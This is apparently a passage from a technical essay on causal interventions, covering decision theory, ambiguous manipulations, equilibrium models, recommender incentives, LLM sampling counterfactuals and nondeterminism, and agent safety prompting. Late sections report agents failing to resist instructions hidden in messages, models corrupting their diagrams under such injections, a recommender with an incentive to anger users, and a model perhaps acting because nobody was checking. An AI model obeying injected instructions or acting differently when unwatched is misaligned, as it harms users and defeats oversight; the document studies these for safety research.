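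Both calculations are correct, and each corresponds to an experiment. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could assign actions to people at random, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. People assigned to take both boxes would leave with $1,000 more on average than people assigned to take only the opaque box. One could also assign decision rules at random before the predictor made his predictions. People assigned the rule of taking only the opaque box would then leave much richer. The disagreement is about which intervention corresponds to *deciding*.

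*Causal decision theory* treats a decision as an intervention on the action. By the time you choose, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and you cannot change that. It seems strange to give up $1,000 for the sake of something you cannot affect. A defender of this view can agree that a different policy would have been better when the predictor made his prediction, and that you should have paid to bind yourself to one, but it is now too late to do so.

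Those who think of deciding as choosing a policy reply that people who reason this way almost always find the opaque box empty. If the predictor succeeds by working out how you deliberate, your deliberation in front of the boxes ends as he foresaw. If you imagine it ending differently while the prediction stays the same, you are imagining that he made a mistake, which he does only 1 per cent of the time.

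I don't think the diagram can settle this dispute, because one can represent deliberation as setting D or as setting Π_D. But it does show what each side holds fixed. The policy calculation is clearly right for a designer choosing a machine's policy, because she chooses it before the predictor examines the machine. Mishra and colleagues describe a similar advantage in a two-player game, where a player who would otherwise earn 2 can earn 3 by visibly committing to an action that would normally be worse for her.

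MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet such situations more often than humans do, because others can copy or inspect an AI system's code. The supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's experiment was a predictor of this kind. It simulated a learner's policy before letting the learner act, and only the evolution strategy, which compares whole policies, learned to pass this test.

A variant with two transparent boxes separates two ideas that the original problem combines. The predictor puts the million in one box if and only if he predicts that you would take only that box *upon seeing it full*. Once you have seen the million, choosing a policy given what you see is the same as choosing an action, and you do best to take both boxes. To take only one, you have to evaluate the policy as though you had not yet looked, which MacDermott and colleagues call being *updateless*. An agent that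 could commit in advance would increase its expected winnings from about $11,000 to $990,010.

The wording about what the predictor foresees also prevents a contradiction. If he predicted your action, you could decide to take one box exactly when the million was missing, and every prediction would be wrong. The diagram would contain a cycle, because the decision and the prediction would affect each other. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend that accurate predictions depend on the decision rule, never on the decision itself.

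Their last case is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who runs the same code. The table compares four ways of evaluating a choice. *Evidential decision theory* treats the action as evidence about everything else, without intervening.

| What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening on the action (causal) | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
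| Treating the action as evidence (evidential) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Intervening on the policy, before looking | one box | one box | defect |
| Intervening on the shared code's output (functional) | one box | one box | cooperate |

The last two rows differ only for the twin. If intervening on your policy means changing what the code produces on your own machine, your twin is unaffected and you should defect. If it means changing what the code produces wherever it runs, your twin changes too and you should cooperate. *Functional decision theory* uses the second meaning.

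We can imagine a world in which the same code has a different output everywhere, but MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody has defined this intervention well enough to say how to learn its effects from observation or experiment. An engineer can install a different program on both machines, but then the twins no longer run the original code.

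## Cholesterol, gas pressure and stolen money: variables with no clean intervention

Doctors measure cholesterol every day, but it can lack a well-defined intervention. Suppose researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. Other researchers test several such diets and get very different results. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use this hypothetical case to question an assumption behind most causal models, that how someone sets a variable doesn't change its effects.

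### One total, two kinds of cholesterol

In the example, total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Each is either low or high. A fifth of people have high HDL and two fifths have high LDL. The two levels are independent, which gives the shares in this table.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
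| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The intervention do(total = medium) could mean either of the two middle rows, so the resulting risk is either 10 or 80 per cent. The risk in the whole population is 48 per cent, so setting everyone's total to medium might help or harm them. Among people who already have a medium total, the risk is 61 per cent because most of them have high LDL, and this figure doesn't describe the effect of either method.

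A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If the trial drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, the researchers would find a risk of 10 per cent, but they could not tell from their results that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol with a risk of 80 per cent. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report the whole range of risks, to average over one's beliefs about the method, or to answer "can't tell".

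That drug also fails Heckerman and Shachter's test for an atomic intervention, which must affect everything else only through the variable it sets. In a patient whose total is medium because his LDL is high, the drug reduces his heart risk from 80 to 10 per cent without changing his total. A drug that changes only LDL would not have this fault, because a given patient's total would then change only when his LDL did. But it could not set every patient's total to every level, since changing LDL alone can never give someone with high HDL a low total.

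Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease is 30 per cent in both middle rows. This makes the effect of a medium total on heart disease *determinate*, meaning it is the same however one produces the total. But high HDL also causes another disease, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of the rest, so the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on how one produces the total. A variable can therefore have a determinate effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another.

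### Money, gas and sex

Heckerman and Shachter consider giving someone a large sum of stolen money and telling him that it is stolen. They ask if this is an atomic intervention on whether he considers himself wealthy. It is if he doesn't care how he becomes wealthy, but most people would care. A man who already considers himself wealthy would still do so after the gift, yet he might well be less happy. The gift would then affect his happiness directly, so it would not be an atomic intervention.

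They use the example to argue against Pearl's framework, because we can't decide whether the gift is atomic without already knowing whether it has a direct effect on happiness. Money obtained honestly can have the same problem, since a pay rise may bring pride and an inheritance usually follows a death. But wealth itself may still have one definite effect on happiness, and the gift may be a bad way to measure it. This differs from the cholesterol example, where the table shows no single effect of total cholesterol on the heart.

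Their gas example has two good interventions that cannot be used together. The gas is in an insulated cylinder with a movable top. Placing weights on the top sets the pressure, and the volume follows. Fixing the top at a chosen height sets the volume, and the pressure follows. Each intervention passes the test on its own, so pressure is a cause of volume with respect to the weights, and volume is a cause of pressure with respect to the fixed top.

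But once something holds the top in place, extra weights press on the support instead of the gas. An SCM with separate nodes for pressure and volume would let us set both to any values we like. In the real cylinder, we could reach most of those combinations only by heating the gas or letting some of it out, which would change something else.

In discussing the effect of sex on breast cancer, Heckerman and Shachter imagine two procedures, microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception and a sex-change operation at birth. Someone could reasonably believe that the microsurgery would change the risk of breast cancer but the operation would not. If sex and cancer are the only variables in the model, both procedures can pass the test, because the microsurgery affects cancer only through sex and the operation doesn't affect cancer at all.

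So passing the test does not guarantee a unique effect. Heckerman and Shachter conclude that for someone with these beliefs, it makes no sense to say that sex causes breast cancer unless we specify the decision that would change sex. One could instead divide "sex" into chromosomes, anatomy and perhaps the entry on a birth certificate, since the two procedures change different ones.

### Systems that have settled down

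The law that relates the gas's pressure, volume and temperature describes it at *equilibrium*, when the top has stopped moving. Researchers often collect data from systems at equilibrium, and a model based on such data can wrongly predict the effects of interventions.

Suppose a heat bath keeps the gas at a constant temperature, so that pressure times volume is 12 at equilibrium. The weights on the top set the pressure at 3, and the gas settles at a volume of 4. In the equilibrium model, the weights determine the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the volume. Now someone clamps the top so that the volume is 2. In the model, do(volume = 2) replaces the function for volume and leaves the pressure at 3, but the actual pressure rises to 6.

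*Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) explains such failures by the order of two operations. We can let a system settle and then intervene on the equilibrium model, or we can intervene on the moving system and then let it settle. Dash proved that the results can differ. He also simulated physical systems and found that when they do, a causal model learned from equilibrium data does not correctly predict interventions. Some interventions prevent a system from settling at all. If the gas pushed on the top with the same force at every volume, nothing would balance a heavier weight, and the top would keep accelerating.

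*Intervening and Letting Go*, by the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, defends equilibrium models by pointing out that releasing the top is also a physical action. The equilibrium model above describes a cylinder with a free top, and it correctly predicts how weights and temperature affect the volume. Clamping the top creates a different system, which needs a different model. That model is also limited, since it cannot predict what will happen when someone releases the top. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) attributes the problem to the graph. The order does not matter if we keep the full set of equations, but it can matter once we reduce them to a graph of conditional independences and treat its arrows as causal.

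Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows how many operations a single do(...) can cover, using a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. At equilibrium, three equations hold:

1. O = I: the outflow through the drain equals the inflow from the tap.
2. O = K√P: the outflow depends on the drain's area K and the pressure P at the drain.
3. P = gD: the pressure depends on gravity g and the depth D.

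With I = 3 and K = g = 1 in convenient units, the outflow is 3, the pressure is 9 and the depth is 9. We can make the depth 4 in at least three ways, each of which replaces a different equation.

| Procedure | Equation replaced | Outflow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the sides down to a height of 4 and let the tub overflow | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Block the drain and send the inflow straight to the outflow once the depth is 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
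| Seal the tub at a height of 4 and keep it full | 3 | 3 | 9 |

An SCM gives each variable its own equation, so it can represent only one of these procedures as do(D = 4). If we solve for outflow, pressure and depth in that order, depth gets equation 3, and do(D = 4) describes the sealed tub. Using this model for the overflowing tub would give the wrong outflow and pressure. Mooij therefore names the replaced equation as well as the variable, writing do(f₁: D = 4) for the overflowing tub. Only six of the nine possible pairs of equation and variable give a solvable system. For instance, we cannot set the outflow to a new value by replacing equation 2, because equation 1 still sets it equal to the inflow.

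Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, deal with the problem by using a *causal constraints model*, which lists the interventions under which each equation holds. In one of their examples, supply equals demand even after someone intervenes on supply or demand, but not after someone fixes the price. In another, a gas at constant volume obeys the gas law under every intervention. If we set its pressure and temperature to values that break the law, a causal constraints model has no solution, whereas an SCM would allow the impossible combination.

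Blom and colleagues also prove that no SCM can completely represent how a basic enzyme reaction settles. The final concentrations can depend on the starting amounts, and an intervention can create or remove this dependence. An SCM built from the reaction rates has several solutions and does not show which one will occur. When an intervention fixes the concentration of the enzyme bound to its target, the reaction can settle only if that concentration has one particular value.

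Such systems may be common outside physics and chemistry. *ACE Bounds; SEMs with Equilibrium Conditions* (2014) quotes the economist Stephen LeRoy on the assumption that one can replace an equation with a constant and leave the others unaltered. He considers it "virtually never satisfied in economic models".

### Must an intervention be something one could do?

Epidemiologists have debated this question for body weight. Miguel Hernán and others hold that we cannot say how many deaths weight loss would prevent until we specify how people would lose the weight. Exercise, surgery and smoking can all reduce weight, but they affect lifespan differently. A comparison of heavy and light people mixes these effects, just as the 61 per cent risk for people with medium cholesterol mixes the two middle rows of the table.

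According to this view, researchers should describe an intervention in enough detail that any remaining differences in how people carry it out do not matter. The description also affects what they need to measure, because people who exercise and people who smoke differ from others in different ways. The statistician Paul Holland held a stricter version, "no causation without manipulation", which he took to mean that attributes such as race and sex cannot be causes.

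Pearl replies that do(X = x) is an idealisation that gets its meaning from the model, whether or not anyone could carry it out. It makes sense to say how the tides would change if the moon were closer, even though nobody can move the moon. He also thinks idealised effects help us predict the effects of real actions. If we know how weight affects the heart, and how a new diet affects weight and everything else that matters, we can work out the diet's effect on the heart before anyone tries it. Most scientific knowledge, he argues, describes what responds to what without mentioning manipulation.

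Pearl's reply works well for the stolen money. We can give the gift its own arrow to happiness, which separates its direct effect from the effect of wealth alone. Total cholesterol is harder. If we include HDL and LDL and define the total from them, do(total = medium) has a definite result. The total changes, but both components stay the same and the heart is unaffected. The total then no longer matches its components, which is impossible by definition.

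Pearl could answer that we should intervene on HDL and LDL instead, and this seems right. But the researchers in the example couldn't have done this, because they didn't know there were two kinds of cholesterol. LDL might itself turn out to have several kinds with different effects. Hernán's requirement protects against such ignorance, since we can learn something useful about a particular drug from a trial even if nobody understands how the drug works.

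Heckerman and Shachter take a position between the two, since the procedure can be imaginary but we have to say which one we mean.

### Incentives concerning race

A variable can have value of information even if there is no clean way to change it, because measuring that value only requires comparing an agent that observes the variable with one that does not. For example, a doctor may benefit from knowing a patient's total cholesterol, even though it is unclear what "changing the total" means.

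Response incentives are more vulnerable. In the grade predictor example, the chance of attending the strong school was 0.7 for students of race 1 and 0.4 for students of race 0. Suppose we ask what would have happened to the students of race 0 if their race had been different. The table gives three possible meanings of this question, with invented chances for each.

| What is different | Chance of attending the strong school | Share who would attend another school |
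|---|---|---|
| Only the name on the university application | 0.4 | 0 |
| How schools and officials see the child's race from birth | 0.5 | at least 0.1 |
| The same, and also the family's income and neighbourhood | 0.7 | at least 0.3 |

If every optimal predictor copies the school, none responds to the change of name, but all respond to the other two changes. The same predictor is therefore counterfactually fair in the first row and unfair in the others. One might object that the last row changes other things besides race, but whether it should depends on what the arrow from race to school represents. The last row is appropriate if the arrow includes the effects of past discrimination on family income. If the arrow includes only how officials treat the child, family income should be a separate variable.

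The result for gender also depends on how gender is changed. Changing it on the application form is close to an atomic intervention, and an optimal predictor need not respond to the change. But if some of the schools were single-sex, a student born with a different sex might have attended another school, and the predictor could have an incentive to respond. To analyze that case, we would need to add an arrow from gender to school in the diagram.

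### Incentives concerning opinion

The definition of an instrumental control incentive avoids part of the problem, because it specifies that a user's opinion changes through another post. But this helps only if the node for opinion includes everything relevant about the user's state of mind.

Suppose a platform gives users one point for being curious about politics and one for being angry about it. A documentary makes users curious and a rant makes them angry, so either one gives them a score of 1. Users then click on 80 per cent of posts if they are angry, 50 per cent if they are curious and 20 per cent if they are neither, so the system shows the rant.

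The score would have been 1 after the documentary too, so in a diagram with a single node for the score, setting it to that value changes nothing. The score therefore has no instrumental control incentive, and the extra clicks appear in the model as a direct effect of the rant. If the diagram has separate nodes for curiosity and anger, we can set anger alone to the value it would have had after the documentary. The users would then be neither curious nor angry, and clicks would fall from 80 to 20 per cent. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on anger, which a diagram with only the score doesn't show.

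Using the score can also make an experiment misleading. To apply the mediation formula, the platform has to set users' opinions. If it produces a score of 1 with a lecture that makes people curious, it will measure a click rate of 50 per cent, but users who have the same score after a rant click 80 per cent of the time.

Claims that an incentive is absent are safest when no part of the variable lies on the relevant path. For example, today's posts cannot change any part of what a user thought yesterday, however we divide opinion. Similarly, designers who reward only predicted clicks can check that the program uses no information about the user's later anger or curiosity.

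Removing the score from the reward would not be enough. In Spirtes and Scheines's graph, total cholesterol has no arrow to the disease that HDL causes, but a diet that changes the total by raising HDL also causes more of that disease. Using standard methods for learning causes from data, we would conclude that manipulating the total has no effect on the disease. If we allow for ambiguous manipulations, the right answer is "can't tell". Similarly, a recommender might have no incentive to change the score but a strong incentive to change the anger that contributes to it.

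A missing path can also mislead us if the diagram describes an equilibrium. Suppose an agent reads the pressure in the gas cylinder and decides whether to sound an alarm. When the top is free, the weights determine the pressure, which affects both the volume and the alarm. No path leads from volume to the alarm, so the graphical criterion implies that volume has no response incentive. But if someone clamps the top in a lower position, the pressure rises and the agent sounds the alarm.

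Opinions and posts might settle into an equilibrium too, if a recommender follows its users' opinions and the posts gradually change those opinions. Persuading users once might have no effect a month later, while persuading them every day might change both their opinions and the posts they see. A diagram with separate variables for each day can represent this difference, unlike a diagram of the settled state.

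Sometimes the method makes no difference to the outcome that matters. In the second cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines note that HDL and LDL give no further information about heart disease once we know total cholesterol. A platform could check for the same pattern by comparing the clicks of users who have the same score but different mixtures of curiosity and anger. If they click equally often, and nothing else distorts the comparison, the platform can treat the score as a single variable when it studies clicks. It can check only the parts of opinion that it has measured.

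## A language model's output: sampling as exogenous noise

Anyone who runs a language model can replace a word in its output and run the program again, whereas we may have no clean way to set a patient's total cholesterol. The noise also seems to be known. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a *sampler* uses random numbers to pick one. The program adds this token to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

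Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe this process as a structural causal model. If S_(i−1) is the prompt and all the text before step i, then

P_i = f_P(S_(i−1)), T_i = f_T(P_i, U_i), S_i = S_(i−1) followed by T_i.

The network f_P computes the probabilities P_i. The sampler f_T then picks the token T_i using the random numbers U_i, which are independent from step to step. The prompt and the random numbers together determine the whole text.

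### Which variable is the decision?

Suppose a company uses a language model to check expense claims. The model reads a claim, writes a short reason and ends with a verdict of "approve", "reject" or "query". To analyse the model's incentives with a SCIM, we have to choose a decision node, and there are at least three candidates.

| Decision | What supplies the policy | Role of the random numbers |
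|---|---|---|
| each token | the network and the sampler | each decision's own exogenous variable |
| the whole response | the network and the sampler, run to the end | one exogenous variable with many parts |
| the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | the training process | noise of the tokens, which are now chance variables |

If we treat each token as a decision, we can fix the policies for later tokens and ask whether the model gains by writing a reason that makes a certain verdict more likely. The reason may then have an instrumental control incentive. If we treat the whole response as one decision, the reason is part of that decision, so we cannot ask this. We can still ask whether the response would have been different if the claim had included a receipt.

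If we treat the weights as the decision, we are asking what training will produce. This fits Kenton and colleagues' view of the training process as the agent.

The choice also determines where the sampler belongs. When the decision is a token or a response, the sampler is part of the policy, so two samplers that give the same probabilities are different policies. A response incentive doesn't depend on which of them the program uses, because it requires every optimal policy to respond. But to know what this particular model would have written about a claim with a receipt, we have to specify the sampler.

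### Two samplers with the same probabilities

The model approves a claim that has no receipt. Its probability of approving the claim was 0.3, and would have been 0.5 with a receipt. Would the model still have approved the claim if there had been a receipt?

The *Gumbel-max* method adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. Each random number is −log(−log u), where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. This formula gives the *Gumbel distribution*, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. Here is one draw of the noise, used for both versions of the claim:

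| Token | Noise | Probability without receipt | Total | Probability with receipt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | 0.2 | −1.61 + 0.20 = −1.41 |
| approve | 1.10 | 0.3 | −1.20 + 1.10 = **−0.10** | 0.5 | −0.69 + 1.10 = **0.41** |
| query | 0.60 | 0.2 | −1.61 + 0.60 = −1.01 | 0.3 | −1.20 + 0.60 = −0.60 |

The model approves the claim in both cases. The receipt raises the total for "approve" by 0.51 and the total for "query" by only 0.41, and it lowers the total for "reject". So with any noise that led the model to approve the claim without a receipt, it also approves the claim with one.

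*Inverse transform sampling* uses a single random number between 0 and 1. It lays the tokens end to end in a fixed order, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token on which the number falls. With the order reject, approve, query, the intervals are:

| Token | Without receipt | With receipt |
|---|---|---|
| reject | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| approve | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
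| query | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

If the number is 0.75, the model approves the claim without a receipt but queries it with one. Given that it approved the claim without a receipt, the number was between 0.5 and 0.8, so there is a one in three chance that a receipt would have changed the approval to a query. If "approve" came first in the order, a receipt could not have this effect.

Across many such claims, the share of verdicts that a receipt would change also depends on the sampler. It is about 31 per cent with Gumbel-max and 40 per cent with inverse transform sampling in the order above. Other samplers with the same probabilities could give any figure from 30 to 100 per cent. As with the school lotteries, we cannot determine which figure is right from data on how often each verdict occurs.

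Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced the Gumbel-max causal model in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to know which hospital patients would have fared differently if a learned policy had chosen their treatment. They showed that, with four possible outcomes, changing only the order of the intervals can change the counterfactual outcome. So they proposed a condition called *counterfactual stability*, under which an intervention can replace the observed outcome with another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor. The Gumbel-max method satisfies this condition. For two outcomes, the condition reduces to an assumption like the absence of defiers among the doctor's patients.

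We can read the code of a language model's sampler, so we don't have to assume how it turns random numbers into tokens. If the company has saved the random numbers, it can add a receipt to the claim, run the program again and see the verdict. However, that verdict would depend on which sampler the company uses. An engineer could replace one sampler with the other and no user could tell, and nobody chose the sampler for its counterfactuals. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the same point about sampling from a given set of probabilities. They prove that if a sampler adds independent noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, the noise must have a Gumbel distribution. This justifies using Gumbel noise for samplers of that kind, but it doesn't cover inverse transform sampling, which works differently.

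Even with a fixed sampler, counterfactuals depend on the choice of decision node. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that the model originally picked. In the example, if the model rejected a claim without a receipt, the probability that it would have rejected the claim with a receipt is 40 per cent instead of 20.

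This is a problem if the same token means something else in the changed text. Suppose the model approves or rejects claims by answering A or B, and approves 70 per cent of them whichever letter means approval. If we swap the letters and keep the noise for each letter, Gumbel-max changes the verdict on 60 per cent of claims. With fresh noise, 42 per cent of verdicts change. If we instead treat the verdict as the decision and attach the noise to "approve" and "reject", no verdicts change.

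### Rewriting a text with the same noise

Chatzi and colleagues first tested their method on a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, about Captain Lyra, who searches for a golden island. They changed her name to Maeve and regenerated everything after the first sentence. With fresh random numbers, the new story differed from the original after a few tokens. With the original random numbers, it matched the original story for longer, but Maeve's lost love returned to her, whereas Lyra had ended up alone.

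Chatzi and colleagues then took 2,000 questions from real conversations and replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. This gave 4,000 edited answers for each of two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The rest of the answer stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew fresh noise. They repeated the test on Llama with inverse transform sampling instead of Gumbel-max. With reused noise, the new answers were still closer to the originals than with fresh noise, but not as close as with Gumbel-max.

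To reuse the original noise, the program has to save the state of the random number generator at each step. Using the same random seed is not enough, because the rewritten part begins at a later step than the original answer did. The method also matches the noise by position. If the new text makes the same point with one extra word, each word after it is sampled with noise that originally helped to pick a different word. One could match the noise by meaning instead, but someone would have to decide which words correspond.

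In another experiment, they asked the models to invent census records, then changed a fictional person's sex or race and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. Median income was the same for men and women in Llama's original records. But when a person's sex was changed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

The average change in income does not depend on the sampler, because the later random numbers are independent of everything before the edit. But the number of people whose income would have stayed the same does depend on the sampler. In Dawid's terms, the average is a "sheep" and the number of unchanged incomes is a "goat".

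Ravfogel and colleagues intervene on a model's weights and ask what an existing text would have been if the edited model had written it. They sample from the noise values that would have made the original model write that text, then run the edited model with the sampled noise, so they don't need the original random numbers.

They used this to look for side effects of MEMIT, an editing method that changes some of a model's weights to alter a single fact. They edited GPT2-XL, an older model, to place the Louvre in Rome, and compared its continuations of 500 unrelated Wikipedia sentences with those of the original model. An ideal edit would have left all the continuations unchanged, but they differed by about 10 to 15 per cent, measured by how much editing it takes to turn one text into the other.

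For 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, the edited model's versions put the Louvre in Rome in 54.6 per cent of cases and still mentioned Paris in 45.4 per cent. The second figure would probably be lower with fresh noise, because the method reuses the noise that led the original model to produce "Paris", which makes "Paris" more likely again.

### Comparing models with the same noise

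When two identical copies of a model each answer a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and sample with independent noise, exactly one of them is correct in 48 per cent of trials. If they share the same noise, they always give the same answer. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to compare different models. It treats the whole model as a variable M and compares do(M = m) with do(M = m′) while keeping the prompt and the noise the same.

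The average difference between two models' scores is the same with shared noise as with separate noise. But if the models tend to succeed on the same noise, shared noise makes the difference vary less, so the evaluator needs fewer samples. On computer science questions, estimating this difference to a given accuracy for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40 per cent fewer samples. For more similar models, the reduction was up to 75 per cent. For very different models, sharing the noise had practically no effect. The method requires the models to have the same vocabulary.

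When judges compare answers in pairs, shared noise can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example in which two questions each have one good and one bad answer. A model wins when it gives the good answer and its rival gives the bad one.

| Model | Chance of a good answer, question 1 | Question 2 | Average win rate, separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
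| m₂ | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| m₃ | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

With separate noise, m₃ ranks first and m₁ last, but with shared noise, m₁ ranks first. This change in ranking suggests that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may come from the randomness of its answers.

I think the problem comes more from the win rate than from the noise, because the win rate counts a tie the same as a loss. Subtracting each model's loss rate from its win rate gives 0.0075 for m₁, 0 for m₃ and −0.0075 for m₂, whichever noise we use. This ranking matches the models' average chances of a good answer.

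Their experiment shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. They had GPT-4o judge the answers of six Llama models to 500 questions, with ten random seeds. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it shared first place, with win rates of 38.6 and 38.3 per cent. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7 and 35.6 per cent, and only the uncompressed model came first. These two models tied 24 per cent more often with shared noise.

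### Noise from other people's requests

At *temperature zero*, the program always picks the most probable token, so the sampler's random numbers have no effect. Identical prompts still often give different answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause to how servers group requests.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and its programs may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. In a code example from *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), the batch size determines how many pieces the program splits a sum into. These rounding differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal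 scores the model outputs, and all the later text then follows from a different token.

*Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post, reports the laboratory's finding that 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the laboratory used programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

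Thinking Machines Lab points out that such a server can be deterministic as a whole, since the same set of requests always gives the same outputs. But an individual user neither sees nor controls the other requests, so their effect is noise to that user. This noise changes the token probabilities before the sampler uses them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies variation in these probabilities instead of the finished text. Fixing the sampler's seed does not remove this variation, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

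The independence assumption fails here because requests in the same batch share its size. The load also lasts from one token to the next, so the disturbances within a single answer are also dependent. The usual fix is to make the batch a variable with arrows to the token probabilities of every request in it. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, add another connection between requests. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the parts a token uses can depend on the other texts the server is processing.

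The batch may not be exogenous in Heckerman and Shachter's sense, because decisions can affect it. If the expense model writes longer reasons, its requests stay on the server longer and share batches with more later requests. A company that submits all its claims at once also changes the server load for each claim. The batch probably has little effect on any one verdict unless two verdicts are almost equally probable. It matters more for long answers, because early rounding differences can grow into different chains of reasoning, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows.

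In counterfactual experiments, saving the sampler's random numbers may therefore not hold all the noise fixed. A researcher who adds a receipt and sees a different verdict should first check that the claim without the receipt still gets the old verdict. Alternatively, she can use programs whose results do not depend on the batch, though these can be slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 20 per cent for matrix multiplication, and warns that the results still depend on the type of chip. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can slow every other request in the batch, reducing the server's total throughput by 56 per cent.

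### Diagrams written in words

So far, researchers have drawn the diagrams of language models themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to draw a causal influence diagram of its own task. The model is part of an agent that can operate a phone or run code. It builds the diagram by calling PyCID functions that add nodes and arrows, and gives each node a name and description. The utility nodes cover helpfulness and safety, and one of the safety nodes is "Privacy Violation". Another function checks the diagram for structural errors such as cycles and disconnected parts.

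The program then turns the diagram into a list of nodes and arrows and puts it at the start of the agent's prompt. The prompt includes instructions to find the agent's current stage in the diagram and reason about the consequences of its next action. After each action, the model can revise the diagram. In one test, a user asked the agent to share the latest message on a phone, and the message contained a verification code. An agent with a standard safety prompt shared the message even though it had written that it should not share sensitive information. The agent with the diagram asked for the user's consent.

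Hahm and colleagues tested the method on four models from 2024. These are their results for GPT-4o:

| Test | Safety prompt | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to run or write risky code | 30.8% | 46.9% |
| Risky code achieves its harmful effect | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Resists instructions hidden in messages or posts (10 tasks) | 1 | 7 |

GPT-4o refused 80 per cent of high-risk phone tasks with the full method but only 37 per cent when it could not revise its first diagram, because many of the risks appeared only after the agent opened a message. Revising the diagram made almost no difference on the code tests, where the risk was visible from the start. The full method roughly tripled the cost of each action. Some agents also completed fewer harmless phone tasks, often because they asked for permission before reading a text message.

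These results show that the whole procedure can make an agent more cautious, but not that the causal arrows are responsible, because the procedure also makes the model name possible harms and reconsider them after each action. Hahm and colleagues compared versions with and without revision, which doesn't separate the effect of the arrows from that of the rest of the procedure. One could test the arrows by giving the agent the same nodes and descriptions with the arrows removed or shuffled.

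That experiment would intervene on the agent's prompt. It would show whether the agent responds to the diagram, not whether the diagram is correct. Removing the verification code from the message on the phone would intervene on the agent's surroundings, and would not require a diagram.

The meaning of do(X = x) inside the diagram is less clear. A node such as "Privacy Violation" has a description but no list of possible values, and the diagram has no functions or noise from which to calculate an intervention's effects. We could still cut the arrows into a node and see which other nodes lie downstream. If the arrows were correct and complete, intervening on that node could not affect any node without a path from it, whatever the functions were. But the checking function cannot verify that the arrows are correct, and a hostile message can corrupt them. When Hahm and colleagues tested Gemini-1.5-Pro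 and Qwen2.5-72B with instructions hidden in messages or posts, both models added incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

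## A language model's internal states: interventions on activations

The expense model approves a claim with no receipt. A developer might suspect that the model believed the claim, or that it believed nobody was checking. To use either explanation in a causal influence diagram, she needs a node such as "what the model believes" and an operation that corresponds to setting it.

A language model turns text into probabilities by computing a very large set of numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer. An engineer can stop the program, overwrite any activation and let the program continue. If she keeps the text, the sampling noise and the order of the arithmetic the same, any other change results from the overwritten activation. This is an atomic intervention in Heckerman and Shachter's sense, where the idle option is to leave the activation alone. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling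 and colleagues (2023) contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure and set so exactly.

Setting an activation to 0.7 is a perfect intervention on that number. It may still be a poor intervention on the belief the developer has in mind, since the activation and the belief are different things.

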